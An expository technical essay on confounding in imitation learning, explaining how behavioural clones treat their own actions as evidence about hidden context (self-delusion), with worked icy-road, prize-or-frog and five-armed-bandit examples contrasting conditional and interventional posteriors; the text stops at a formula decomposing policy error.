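# Confounding and systematic error in imitation learning from expert demonstrations

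## Learning from an expert who knows more than the learner

Imitation learning means learning how to act from records of an expert acting. It suits tasks that a person can demonstrate more easily than an engineer can specify, and driving is the usual example. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out that it is hard to write a scoring rule that covers every situation on the road, and that experimenting in traffic is a bad idea, but that watching good drivers is usually possible.

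Most imitation learning methods assume that the learner can see everything the expert acted on, but often it can't. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who slow down because the weather forecast warns of ice, even where no ice is visible on the road. A self-driving car that learns from recordings of these drivers has sensors but no forecast. In the recordings, low speed goes with ice because the drivers knew about the ice. The car's own speed carries no such information, but if the car interprets it as one could interpret a driver's speed, it will infer from going fast that the road is clear.

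How does a learner that copies an expert who knows more than it does start treating its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew? Why don't more demonstrations of the same kind correct this mistake? When is the mistake harmless, and what corrects it when it isn't?

### Policies, histories and behavioural cloning

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the current observation does not contain enough information for the learner, the policy can take as input the whole history of observations and actions so far in the episode, $h_t = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_t)$, where $s$ is the learner's observation and $a$ is the action.

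Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the task as supervised prediction of the expert's next action, and it picks the policy $\pi$ that minimises the log-loss over the recorded data $D$:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(h,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid h).$$

The loss on each recorded action is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave it. The loss is 0 for an action with probability 1, about 0.69 for probability 0.5, and about 2.3 for probability 0.1. The average loss is lowest when $\pi(a \mid h)$ equals the frequency with which the expert takes action $a$ after history $h$. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, behavioural cloning converges to $P(a \mid h)$, the best available prediction of what the expert does next. The method then uses this prediction for a different task, choosing actions.

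(The main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, first infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy to maximise that reward.)

Behavioural cloning is off-policy, meaning that it trains only on situations that the expert reached. On-policy methods also train on situations that the learner reaches, so recordings alone are not enough. The learner has to act in the real environment or in a simulator, and some of these methods also need an expert to say what he or she would have done.

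Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a cloned policy with exact probabilities earns the same expected reward as the expert under two conditions. The learner's inputs must include every recorded variable that the expert's actions depend on, and no hidden variable may influence both those actions and what follows them. The icy road violates the second condition.

### The hidden context

The hidden context is whatever the expert acts on that the learner cannot see. In the icy road example, it is the state of the surface, assuming the forecast is accurate, so that forecast and ice count as one variable. Vuorio and colleagues assume that the context stays fixed throughout an episode, and they admit that this may be too restrictive for a car that crosses many different stretches of road. The assumption is still a useful starting point, because a fixed context gives the learner time to infer it.

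A gap in knowledge between expert and learner can be deliberate. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) cites examples from work on walking robots, self-driving and motion planning. In these examples, engineers train an expert in simulation using information that no real sensor would supply, then use it to teach a learner that has only a subset of the expert's inputs.

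Two causal diagrams describe the situation. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. In the expert's diagram, arrows run from the ice to the driver's choice of speed on every stretch of road, and from both the ice and the choice of speed to what happens next, such as a skid or a longer braking distance. In the learner's diagram, the arrows from the ice to the outcomes remain, but arrows from the history to the actions replace those from the ice to the actions. Ice can still affect the car's speed, but only indirectly, when the tyres slip, a sensor registers the slip, and the policy responds.

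In symbols, with $c$ for the context and $T$ for the probability of the next observation, an episode has probability

$$p(c)\,p(s_1)\prod_i \pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, c)\,T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

when the expert acts, and

$$p(c)\,p(s_1)\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\,T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

when the learner does. Only the factor for the actions changes: $c$ appears in the expert's and not in the learner's. Off-policy training matches neither diagram once the learner is driving. As Swamy and colleagues observe, it amounts to assuming that the expert took every action up to the present moment and then handed over control.

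A history can help the learner infer conditions that only the expert observes. Suppose the road is icy on one day in five, and that on each stretch of road the driver goes slowly with probability 0.9 if there is ice and 0.1 if there is not. Over all days the driver goes slowly on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of stretches. A cloned policy without memory also goes slowly 26% of the time, but at random, whether or not there is ice. A policy with memory can do better, because tyre slips over time provide evidence about the surface. But the history also includes the car's own earlier choices of speed.

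### Seeing a slow car and slowing a car

Ice is a confounder, a variable that influences both the actions and what follows them, and so creates a correlation that the actions do not cause. To show the effect with the invented numbers, we can also assume that cars skid only on ice, with probability 0.3 on a fast stretch and 0.1 on a slow one.

| | Probability of ice | Probability of a skid |
|---|---|---|
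| A recorded driver goes slowly | 69% | 6.9% |
| A recorded driver goes fast | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Someone sets the speed to slow without knowing about the ice | 20% | 2% |
| Someone sets the speed to fast without knowing about the ice | 20% | 6% |

In the recordings, slow stretches have more than eight times as many skids as fast ones, even though driving slowly cuts the risk of skidding to a third. The correlation has the wrong sign because the drivers drove slowly mostly when there was ice.

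The upper two rows come from conditioning, which means updating beliefs after observing an event, including beliefs about what may have caused it. Of the recorded stretches, 26% are slow and 18% are both slow and icy, so the probability of ice given a slow driver is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. The lower two rows come from intervention, written $do(a)$, which means setting an action independently of its usual causes. In the diagram, an intervention cuts every arrow that points into the action. If a passenger who knows nothing about the forecast picks the speed by tossing a coin, the speed gives no information about the ice, and the probability of ice stays at 20%.

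Bareinboim and colleagues construct a clinical example of the same kind of reversal. Physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients and another to everyone else, and older patients recover less often on either treatment. If the example's one free coefficient is 0.2, none of the patients on the first treatment recover in the records, while 25% of those on the second do. If the treatments were assigned regardless of age, 40% would recover on the first and 20% on the second. A learner without access to the patients' ages would mistake the worse treatment for the better one.

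After intervening on an action, the learner can still learn from the outcome. In the invented example, if the coin selects fast and the car skids, the road must be icy. The skid is informative because the intervention leaves the arrow from ice to skids intact. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) concludes that any model that generates its own actions can learn from their effects, but not from having chosen them. This rule depends on the direction of the arrows. If the action came first and helped bring about the context, choosing it would give the learner information about the context.

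A confounder can therefore cause two problems that the literature does not always distinguish. The learner may wrongly estimate what an action does, as in the clinic, or it may treat its own action as evidence about the hidden context, which is called self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote that their subject is self-delusion and that it has nothing to do with ordinary observational confounding. That slightly overstates the difference, since one hidden variable can cause both problems, but a learner could know exactly how speed affects skidding and still wrongly treat its own speed as evidence about the hidden context.

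*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden confounders that the expert observes, which are privileged information, from those the expert does not observe, which add noise to the demonstrations. An unnoticed gust that pushes on both the steering wheel and the car would be noise. A forecast is privileged information, and the icy-road problem arises because the expert has it and the learner does not.

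### Three sources of failure

A cloned policy can perform badly for reasons that have nothing to do with hidden context, and the remedies differ.

Random prediction error comes from having a limited number of recordings, and collecting more of the same kind reduces it. If the true frequency of slow driving is 26%, an estimate from 100 independent stretches will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and one from 10,000 stretches by less than half a point.

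Drift happens when the learner's own mistakes carry it into situations that the expert never visited. The recordings don't show how to act there, so the learner is more likely to make another mistake, which leads it further away. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) discusses this under its usual name, covariate shift, which means that the situations the policy meets in use differ from those it trained on. In the worst case, one error spoils every step after it. If the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, it has $T$ chances to err and each error can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps grows like $T^2\varepsilon$. If the learner could always recover at once, that number would grow like $T\varepsilon$.

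Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound as a worst case but find that plain behavioural cloning solves the benchmarks researchers commonly used to study the problem. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, with the log-loss, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the episode, provided the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies is not too complex.

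Dealing with confounding does not remove drift, however. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes by cloning an expert, after using a causal diagram to exclude a misleading compass from the learner's inputs. In a medium maze, where a successful run took about 300 steps, the clone succeeded 88.9% as often as the expert. In a large maze, where runs took about 700 steps, the figure was 71.2%. The robot followed the expert's path at first, then wandered off it and could not get back. For a humanoid robot, on runs of more than 1,000 steps, the figure was 30.8%, but its body was also harder to control, so the length of the task was not the only difference.

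Confounding can occur without prediction error or drift. Suppose the car on the icy road has a perfect clone of the drivers' behaviour, with every probability exactly right. On the first stretch it goes slowly 26% of the time, as the drivers did. It starts fast on ice far more often than they did, so it more often skids after a fast start, but every history it can have at the start of the second stretch also occurs in the recordings. Now suppose the first stretch was fast and the sensors picked up nothing about the surface. In the recordings, a fast stretch is followed by a slow one only 12% of the time, because drivers who went fast mostly knew the road was clear. The clone also goes slowly 12% of the time, but its fast start was not based on any knowledge of the surface. The probability of ice is still one in five, and a policy that ignored its own earlier choice would go slowly 26% of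 the time. Until evidence about the surface arrives, the mistake does not worsen average performance, because a slow start leads to an error in the opposite direction. Once a tyre slips, a car that started fast gives the slip too little weight.

Vuorio and colleagues ran an experiment that nearly isolates this. The task had five slot-machine arms, one of which paid out three times as often as the others. The expert knew which arm this was and pulled it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so the recordings covered every arm. To rule out errors from a small dataset, they generated new expert data for every training update. The cloned network, which had a memory, predicted the expert's choices almost exactly as well as the optimal predictor. When it had to choose the arms itself, it did much worse than the expert.

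The optimal predictor, calculated from the known probabilities rather than trained, failed in the same way as the trained one. Its predictions are exact even in situations that are rare in the expert's data, such as long runs on a wrong arm, so drift into those situations does not explain its failure.

Researchers disagree about whether the effect of missing context is a form of covariate shift. Swamy and colleagues say it is, because the learner's histories come from a different distribution than the expert's. Vuorio and colleagues call drift "qualitatively different", since it occurs without any hidden variable. The first classification is defensible, because the histories do differ in distribution once the learner has acted, but separating the two failures is more useful for diagnosis. A drifting learner predicts the expert's actions badly in the situations it has reached, whereas a confounded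 learner may predict them perfectly and still choose badly. Both failures differ from causal confusion, in which the learner relies on something visible that correlates with the expert's action but did not cause it.

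## How a learner's own action becomes false evidence

The prize-or-frog problem from *Shaking the foundations* illustrates self-delusion with a single choice between two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and opens it. A learner then has to get the prize by copying the expert.

Let $c$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that someone opens, and $o$ what they find. The expert's episodes follow these probabilities:

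$$P(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(a \mid c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = c \\ 0 & \text{if } a \neq c \end{cases}, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid c, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = c \\ 0 & \text{if } a \neq c \end{cases}$$

The records leave out $c$. The expert opens box 1 in half of them and box 2 in the other half, always finding the prize and never a frog.

### Predicting and acting, with and without the context

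The learner either sees where the prize is or doesn't, and it either predicts the expert's action or opens a box itself. Only one of these four combinations leads to an error.

| | The learner predicts the expert | The learner opens a box |
|---|---|---|
| It sees where the prize is | Predicts the expert's choice and a prize, both correctly | Opens the right box and correctly predicts a prize |
| It does not see where the prize is | Gives each box probability 1/2, then correctly predicts a prize once the expert has opened one | Opens a box at random, then predicts a prize with certainty and is wrong half the time |

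If the learner sees $c$, nothing else is uncertain. It can predict the expert's choice or make the same choice itself.

If $c$ is hidden and the learner is only watching, it has to average over the two arrangements, so $P(a) = \sum_c P(a \mid c)P(c) = 1/2$ for each box. Once the expert opens box 1, the learner is justified in concluding that the prize is there, with $P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1$, because the expert never misses.

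Now suppose the learner has to choose without seeing $c$. A behavioural clone samples its action from $P(a)$, which amounts to tossing a coin, so its choice doesn't depend on where the prize is. But in the records the model learned from, a prize followed every choice, so whichever box the learner opens, the model still predicts a prize with probability 1.

The expert's perfection makes the example extreme and adds a second difficulty, because records of an expert who never opens the wrong box contain no evidence about what happens when someone does. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on causal models for robot manipulation, treats such evidence as a separate requirement, since even without confounding, a deterministic policy supplies none about the actions it never takes. An expert who sometimes makes mistakes removes that difficulty. If the expert opens the right box 90% of the time, one record in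 ten contains a frog and the model learns $P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 0.9$, but the learner still finds the prize only half the time.

### The factor that makes the difference

When the expert opens a box, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{P(c)\,P(a \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(a \mid c')}.$$

For box 1, the numerator in Bayes' rule is 1/2 × 1 if the prize is there and 1/2 × 0 if it is not, so the posterior probability that the prize is there is 1.

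When the learner chooses without seeing $c$, the probability of its action cannot depend on $c$. Call this probability $Q(a)$. It replaces the expert's $P(a \mid c)$:

$$P(c \mid do(a)) = \frac{P(c)\,Q(a)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,Q(a)} = P(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

$Q(a)$ cancels regardless of its value, so a learner that always opens box 1 learns no more from its choice than one that chooses by coin toss.

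What the learner finds in the box is real evidence, though, and both ways of updating include it:

$$P(c \mid a, o) \propto P(c)\,P(a \mid c)\,P(o \mid c, a)$$

$$P(c \mid do(a), o) \propto P(c)\,P(o \mid c, a)$$

The two posteriors differ only in $P(a \mid c)$, the expert's probability of the action. Suppose the learner opens box 1 and finds a frog. The interventional posterior puts the prize in box 2. With a perfect expert, the conditional posterior is undefined, because the model assigns zero probability to the expert opening box 1 and finding a frog. With the 90% expert, the conditional posterior also puts the prize in box 2, because the frog rules out box 1 however strongly the learner had believed in it.

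The predictions for the contents of the box follow from the beliefs about $c$:

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_c P(o \mid c, a)\,P(c \mid a)$$

$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_c P(o \mid c, a)\,P(c)$$

The formula for $P(o \mid do(a))$ is the back-door adjustment. A back-door path connects an action to an outcome but starts with an arrow into the action, as $a \leftarrow c \rightarrow o$ does here. The adjustment calculates the effect of the action for each value of $c$, then averages the results using the probabilities of $c$ before anyone acted. For either box this gives 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2. If the learner can see $c$, there is nothing to average over, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

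The adjustment requires $P(o \mid c, a)$, the chance of a prize for each combination of location and choice. Records that omit $c$ do not directly give this probability, so the formula defines the right answer but not a way to compute it from the demonstrations.

*WhatIf* points out that partial observability creates confounding only if the policy that produced the records used the unrecorded information. If the expert had been guessing too, $P(a \mid c)$ would be 1/2 for both locations and would cancel just as $Q(a)$ does. The records would then contain as many frogs as prizes, and the learner's predictions about its own choices would be correct.

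### The same records with the causes reversed

Suppose both boxes start empty and, once someone picks a box, a stagehand puts the prize in it and the frog in the other. The records look the same as before, but the choice now determines the location, and the joint probability factors as $P(a)\,P(c \mid a)$. Intervening on the choice replaces $P(a)$ and leaves $P(c \mid a)$ unchanged, so $P(c \mid do(a)) = P(c \mid a)$. The learner is therefore right to condition on its own action and expect a prize in whichever box it opens.

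Adding $c$ to the records would not reveal which story is true, because both stories give the same probability to every combination of location, choice and outcome. Someone has to supply the causal order, for instance by noting that the expert received the location before choosing. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, point out more generally that two causal models can represent the same joint distribution but predict different effects for the same intervention.

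### Where the idea comes from

According to Vuorio and colleagues, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun were the first to describe this mistake, in two papers that reached print in 2010. In the shorter one, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009), they write that "it does not make any sense to use one's own actions to do inference".

Suppose a statistician fits a model to a data point $x_1$ and then draws a simulated value $x_2$ from the model. She would not treat $x_2$ as new evidence about the model's parameters, because it came from the model. Now suppose the the source of the data receives $x_2$ and produces $x_3$ in response. $x_3$ is evidence about the parameters, but she can interpret it only if she knows which $x_2$ the source was responding to. She therefore conditions on $x_2$ when she calculates the likelihood of $x_3$, but leaves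 out the likelihood of $x_2$ itself.

This rules out deleting the learner's own actions from its history. A learner that finds a frog but has forgotten which box it opened knows nothing about where the prize is. It has to remember which box it opened to interpret what it found, without treating its choice of that box as evidence about where the prize is.

The formal problem in both papers starts with a set of possible environments and an expert suited to each. A designer wants a single agent that behaves as much like the right expert as possible, but does not know in advance which environment the agent will face. For an agent that only watches, the best solution is a Bayesian mixture of the experts, which updates its weights after every action and every observation. Ortega and Braun prove that the best solution for an agent that acts, which they call the Bayesian control rule, updates the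 weights only after observations.

In a small simulation, Ortega and Braun compared an agent that counts its own actions as evidence with one that counts only observations. In each of the two environments, the suitable expert took its favoured action 90% of the time, while the matching observation came up only 60% of the time. The first agent therefore multiplied the odds between the experts by 9 for each action but by only 1.5 for each observation. It settled on the right expert in some runs and the wrong one in others. The agent that counted only observations always settled on the right expert.

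### Conditional and interventional policies

In a longer episode, the extra factor enters again with every action. In the notation of the icy road, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $T$ gives the probability of the next observation, the conditional policy is

$$\pi_{\text{cond}}(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_c \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t, c)\; p_{\text{cond}}(c \mid h_t),$$

$$p_{\text{cond}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i<t} \pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, c)\; T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

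This is the policy that behavioural cloning converges to, and the optimal predictor that failed on the five slot-machine arms.

The interventional policy leaves the expert's action probabilities out of the inference:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_c \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t, c)\; p_{\text{int}}(c \mid h_t),$$

$$p_{\text{int}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i<t} T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

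Both policies work out what the expert would do in each context and weight the answers by how probable each context is. They differ only in how they arrive at the weights. The past actions $a_i$ still appear inside $T$ in the interventional version, as $x_2$ does in the statistician's calculation. (One way to follow this policy is to draw a context at random from $p_{\text{int}}$ and do what the expert would do in it.)

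The numbers from the icy road example show how much the two can differ. Suppose the car happens to start slowly, stays slow, and does not skid.

| Slow stretches so far, without a skid | Ice, conditional | Ice, interventional | Next stretch slow, conditional | Next stretch slow, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 64% | 25% |
| 2 | 94% | 17% | 85% | 23% |
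| 3 | 99% | 15% | 89% | 22% |

Each stretch without a skid is weak evidence against ice, so the interventional probability of ice falls a little at every step. The conditional probability rises to near certainty on the same observations, because each slow stretch multiplies the odds of ice by 9 (0.9 against 0.1), while the missing skid reduces them by only 10% (0.9 against 1). The factor of 9 would be correct if the driver had seen the forecast.

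On a clear road, a human driver goes slowly on all of the first three stretches in 0.1% of trips, compared with 14% for the conditional policy and 1.5% for the interventional policy. The interventional policy can't match the driver at the start because it doesn't yet know what the driver knows, but it doesn't treat its own guesses as evidence.

These formulas assume that the context stays fixed. *Shaking the foundations* extends the interventional posterior to a context that can change at every step. The learner multiplies its previous beliefs by the probability of the latest observation and by the probability of each way the context could change next, again leaving out the probability of its own action.

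### A Bayesian who knows who acted

One might object that this describes a bad Bayesian. A good one conditions on all its information, including the fact that it opened the box itself, and shouldn't need a special operator for its own actions.

The objection is correct for an ideal reasoner. Self-delusion comes from using the expert's action probabilities for actions the expert did not take, and a reasoner that tracks who acted avoids this. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 or 0, depending on where the prize is, while the learner opens it with probability 1/2 in either case. So when the learner conditions on having chosen box 1 itself, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each location at 1/2. The same holds in long episodes, where a reasoner that knows it has been acting replaces $\pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, c)$ in the conditional posterior with its own policy $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$. Since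 its own policy does not depend on $c$ once the history is given, that term cancels, leaving the interventional posterior.

This also resolves a doubt about whether the learner's later actions count as interventions. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), which studies how a system can correct its own causal mistakes, counts an action on a variable as an intervention only if whatever sets the action is independent of the variable's usual causes. Slowing down after a tyre slip does not meet this condition, because ice caused the slip. But the slip is already in the car's history, so slowing down adds no information beyond that history. A roadside observer without access to the car's sensors could still learn about the ice from the car's speed.

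Much of control engineering avoids this problem because engineers usually treat the controller as outside the probabilistic model. An action then selects the distribution of the next observation but has no probability of its own to update on. Ortega and Braun argue that control methods have succeeded without interventions because a decision maker who settles on one policy gives it probability 1, which makes conditioning and intervening agree. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) avoids the problem in its proofs by assuming that an agent's actions are fixed inputs and do not update its beliefs about the hidden variable. A behavioural clone lacks this protection because it consists entirely of a prediction of actions.

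A clone also differs from the ideal reasoner in the objection because its input, the history "box 1", is the same whoever opened the box. An engineer could add an input for $w$, but its value would always be "expert" in records of the expert. The log-loss would never score a prediction made with the value "learner", so training would leave those predictions undetermined. The model does not contain the hypothesis that someone who didn't know the location chose the box, so more evidence cannot make that hypothesis more probable.

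*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a stock trader whose records have the same gap. The trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall and buys or sells accordingly, so in the records both buying and selling lead to a profit. A model trained on these records predicts a profit from whatever it does. This prediction is accurate for the trader, and a larger model would make the same one.

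Records from both informed and uninformed people can partly solve this problem. Suppose that nine in ten of the people in the prize-or-frog records knew the location and the rest guessed, but the records don't mark which were which. The model then predicts a prize with probability 0.95 after any choice. If a frog turns up, it infers that the chooser does not know where the prize is. Over a longer episode, such a model could learn from its own failures to give its choices less weight as evidence. But it would start each episode by assigning a 90% probability to the chooser being informed, even when the model itself was choosing.

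To get this right from the start, the model must distinguish its own actions from the expert's and be trained on histories that contain its own. *Shaking the foundations* suggests treating an observed action and the same action chosen by the model as two different symbols. This greatly increases the number of histories for which the model has to learn the right prediction. Three past events with two possible values each give 8 histories, but if each event can also be either observed or chosen by the model, there are 64. The paper compares this distinction to one in the brain, where the motor system sends a copy of its commands to the sensory system, which helps to separate self-produced sensations from outside events. Researchers have proposed that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

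The training histories are harder to get than the symbols because recombining pieces of the recordings does not produce them. Suppose that during training the model picks box 2 in an episode where the expert picked box 1. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next, because nobody opened box 2. The trainer could switch to a recording in which the expert did open box 2, but in that recording the prize is in box 2.

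## Why the error is systematic and does not shrink with more data

The slot-machine task on which Vuorio and colleagues tested their clone comes from *Shaking the foundations* and is small enough to work out by hand. One of the five arms is the right one. The expert pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A pull succeeds with probability 3/4 on the right arm and 1/4 on any other. The learner sees every pull and whether it succeeded, but not which arm is right.

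### After one failed pull

Suppose the learner's first pull is arm 3, and it fails. All five arms started at probability 1/5. A failure is three times as likely on a wrong arm as on the right one, so the belief in arm 3 should fall. The interventional posterior, which uses only the outcome, is

$$p_{\text{int}}(3) = \frac{\tfrac14}{\tfrac14 + 4\cdot\tfrac34} = \frac{1}{13}.$$

The conditional posterior also includes the expert's probability of pulling arm 3, which is 0.6 if arm 3 is right and 0.1 if it isn't:

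$$p_{\text{cond}}(3) = \frac{0.6\cdot\tfrac14}{0.6\cdot\tfrac14 + 4\cdot 0.1\cdot\tfrac34} = \frac{0.15}{0.45} = \frac13.$$

The learner pulls arm 3 at random, sees it fail, and becomes more confident in that arm. It treats the pull as six-to-one evidence for arm 3 and the failure as only three-to-one evidence against it. If the pull had succeeded, the conditional posterior for arm 3 would have been 9/11 and the interventional posterior 3/7.

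In the records where the expert pulled an arm first and failed, that arm was the right one a third of the time. So 1/3 is the correct probability for a recorded expert, and a clone that had learned any other value would predict less accurately.

The effect on the next pull is modest. The clone repeats arm 3 with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 27%, compared with 14% under the interventional policy. But the clone then treats each repetition as further evidence.

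### Why contrary feedback does not dislodge the belief

Suppose the learner has become nearly certain that a wrong arm, $j$, is the right one. It then behaves as the expert would if $j$ were right, pulling $j$ on 60% of steps and each other arm on 10%. The table lists each event that can happen on one step and how it changes the odds of $j$ against the right arm.

| What happens | How often | Conditional odds of $j$ multiply by | Interventional odds of $j$ multiply by |
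|---|---|---|---|
| The learner pulls $j$ and fails | 45% | 2 | 1/3 |
| The learner pulls $j$ and succeeds | 15% | 18 | 3 |
| The learner pulls the right arm and succeeds | 7.5% | 1/18 | 1/3 |
| The learner pulls the right arm and fails | 2.5% | 1/2 | 3 |
| The learner pulls one of the other three arms | 30% | 1 | 1 |

Failures on $j$ are the most common event, and under the conditional posterior each one doubles the odds that $j$ is the right arm. The learner would therefore grow more certain of $j$ even if $j$ failed every time. Only pulling the right arm can lower these odds, and the learner does so on a tenth of its steps.

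Because successive factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the average change in the log-odds gives the long-run direction. It is easy to write down for any number of arms. Let $K$ be the number of arms, $e$ the probability that the expert pulls an arm other than the right one, and $o$ the probability that the feedback misleads (a failure on the right arm or a success on a wrong one). The expected change per step in the log-odds of $j$ against the right arm is

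$$\Delta = \left(1-e-\frac{e}{K-1}\right)\ln\frac{(1-e)(K-1)}{e} \;-\; \left(1-e+\frac{e}{K-1}\right)(1-2o)\ln\frac{1-o}{o}.$$

The term before the minus sign comes from the learner's own pulls. A pull of $j$ adds $\ln\frac{(1-e)(K-1)}{e}$ and a pull of the right arm subtracts the same amount, but the learner pulls $j$ more often. The term after the minus sign comes from the feedback. Feedback on either $j$ or the right arm subtracts $(1-2o)\ln\frac{1-o}{o}$ on average, and feedback on the other arms doesn't distinguish between those two.

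With $K = 5$, $e = 0.4$ and $o = 0.25$, the pulls add 0.5 × ln 6 = 0.90 and the feedback subtracts 0.7 × 0.5 × ln 3 = 0.38. This gives $\Delta$ = +0.51, so the odds of the wrong arm typically grow a hundredfold every nine steps. With an interventional posterior, which includes only the feedback term, the same behaviour would cut the odds a hundredfold every twelve steps.

Despite the positive average, a run of lucky pulls on the right arm could still reverse the learner's belief, but this is unlikely and becomes less likely as the episode goes on. If the learner keeps acting as though it were certain, odds of a thousand to one have at most about a 3% chance of ever falling back to even, and odds of a million to one have at most about a 0.1% chance.

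The log-odds of $j$ against each of the other wrong arms also rise, by an average of 0.62 per step. They rise more slowly against the right arm, but they still rise. If the learner settles on the right arm instead, the log-odds of that arm rise by 1.28 per step, because the learner's pulls and the feedback agree. A belief in any of the five arms therefore sustains itself once the learner holds it, and the first few pulls mostly determine which arm that is. The learner does recover from a wrong belief if the feedback is reliable enough compared with the expert's pulls, because $\Delta$ is then negative.

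Swamy and colleagues call the resulting behaviour latching, in which the learner repeats an early action because it treats having taken that action as evidence that it was right. They note that engineers had reported the same pattern in the steering, braking and acceleration of driving systems.

*Shaking the foundations* gives three conditional and three interventional sample runs of 20 pulls each, in which arm 1 is the right arm. In one conditional run, the learner pulled arm 3 nineteen times and succeeded five times, about what a wrong arm should yield. Based on the successes and failures alone, arm 1 is about 20,000 times as likely as arm 3 to be right. The conditional posterior on the same history gives odds of about 31 billion to one in favour of arm 3. Two of the conditional runs ended on a wrong arm, while all three interventional runs ended mostly on arm 1.

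(Three runs illustrate the effect but don't measure it, and these are more repetitive than the stated probabilities would predict. A learner certain of arm 3 should still pull something else 40% of the time, so a streak of 18 pulls like the one in that run should turn up about once in 10,000 attempts. The posteriors depend only on the history and the model, so they stand either way.)

### Two thousand steps at chance

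Swamy and colleagues tested the same task over longer episodes and at many noise levels. Their learners needed no training because they updated exact Bayesian posteriors. The learners differed only in whether they counted their own pulls as evidence, so any difference in their results came from that choice. Swamy and colleagues also forced each learner to pull a different arm occasionally, which guaranteed it would keep sampling all five.

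In one setting, the expert pulled a wrong arm 20% of the time and the feedback was misleading 30% of the time. On average over 100 trials, the learner that did not treat its own pulls as evidence matched the expert after 2,000 steps. The learner that treated them as evidence was still pulling the right arm about one time in five, the same rate as guessing.

The formula gives $\Delta$ = +1.79 for these values, more than three times the figure for the original task, because a more accurate expert makes each pull look more informative. (If the forced exploration comes on top of the expert-like errors already in the formula, $\Delta$ is still about +1.3.) Over 2,000 steps, the feedback a latched learner receives favours the right arm by a factor of roughly $10^{250}$, but its own pulls, misread as the expert's, favour the wrong arm by a factor of roughly $10^{1806}$. Both exponents grow in proportion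 to the number of steps, so the combined evidence still favours the wrong arm after a longer run.

### A bias rather than noise

A learner that pulls arms at random on every step could also average one in five, but it behaves very differently from one that latches onto a random arm. In the original task, the first learner would pull the right arm about 20 times in an episode of 100 steps, give or take 4. The second pulls it about 60 times in a fifth of its episodes and about 10 times in the rest. That also averages 20 (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10), so a score averaged over episodes is the same for both.

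A statistical result explains where the certainty comes from. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) studies a procedure in which a Bayesian draws the next data point from her own predictions, updates on it as though it were real, and repeats this indefinitely. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, her belief converges to a single value of the unknown parameter, and that value is a random draw from her initial belief. The procedure is useful for computation because she can run it many times and use the spread of the final values to measure her actual uncertainty.

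A clone does the same thing unintentionally. Suppose the feedback in the bandit carried no information, with success equally likely on every arm. The clone draws each pull from its own predictions, then updates on it as though the expert had chosen it. It eventually becomes certain of one arm, and each arm is equally likely to be the one it settles on. Averaged over many episodes, its belief in any given arm stays at 1/5, so it has learned nothing. But within a single episode it becomes as certain as a learner that had watched the expert for hours. Real feedback makes the clone more likely to settle on the right arm, though in the 2,000-step setting it was too weak to make a visible difference.

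The error therefore pushes the clone towards overconfidence and repetition. Averaging the predictions of ten clones trained on different samples of recordings would partly cancel random errors, but not this one, because all ten converge to the same conditional policy. Their predictions would match on any given history, so checking for disagreement between models wouldn't reveal the problem. An engineer could detect it by running one clone through the same situation many times, because the clone would settle on different arms in different runs, with high confidence each time.

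### What more data and larger models change

After a failed first pull, the clone should repeat the arm with probability 14% and instead repeats it with probability 27%. For a trained policy $\hat\pi$, the distance from the policy that the learner needs has two parts:

$$\hat\pi - \pi_{\text{int}} = (\hat\pi - \pi_{\text{cond}}) + (\pi_{\text{cond}} - \pi_{\text{int}}).$$

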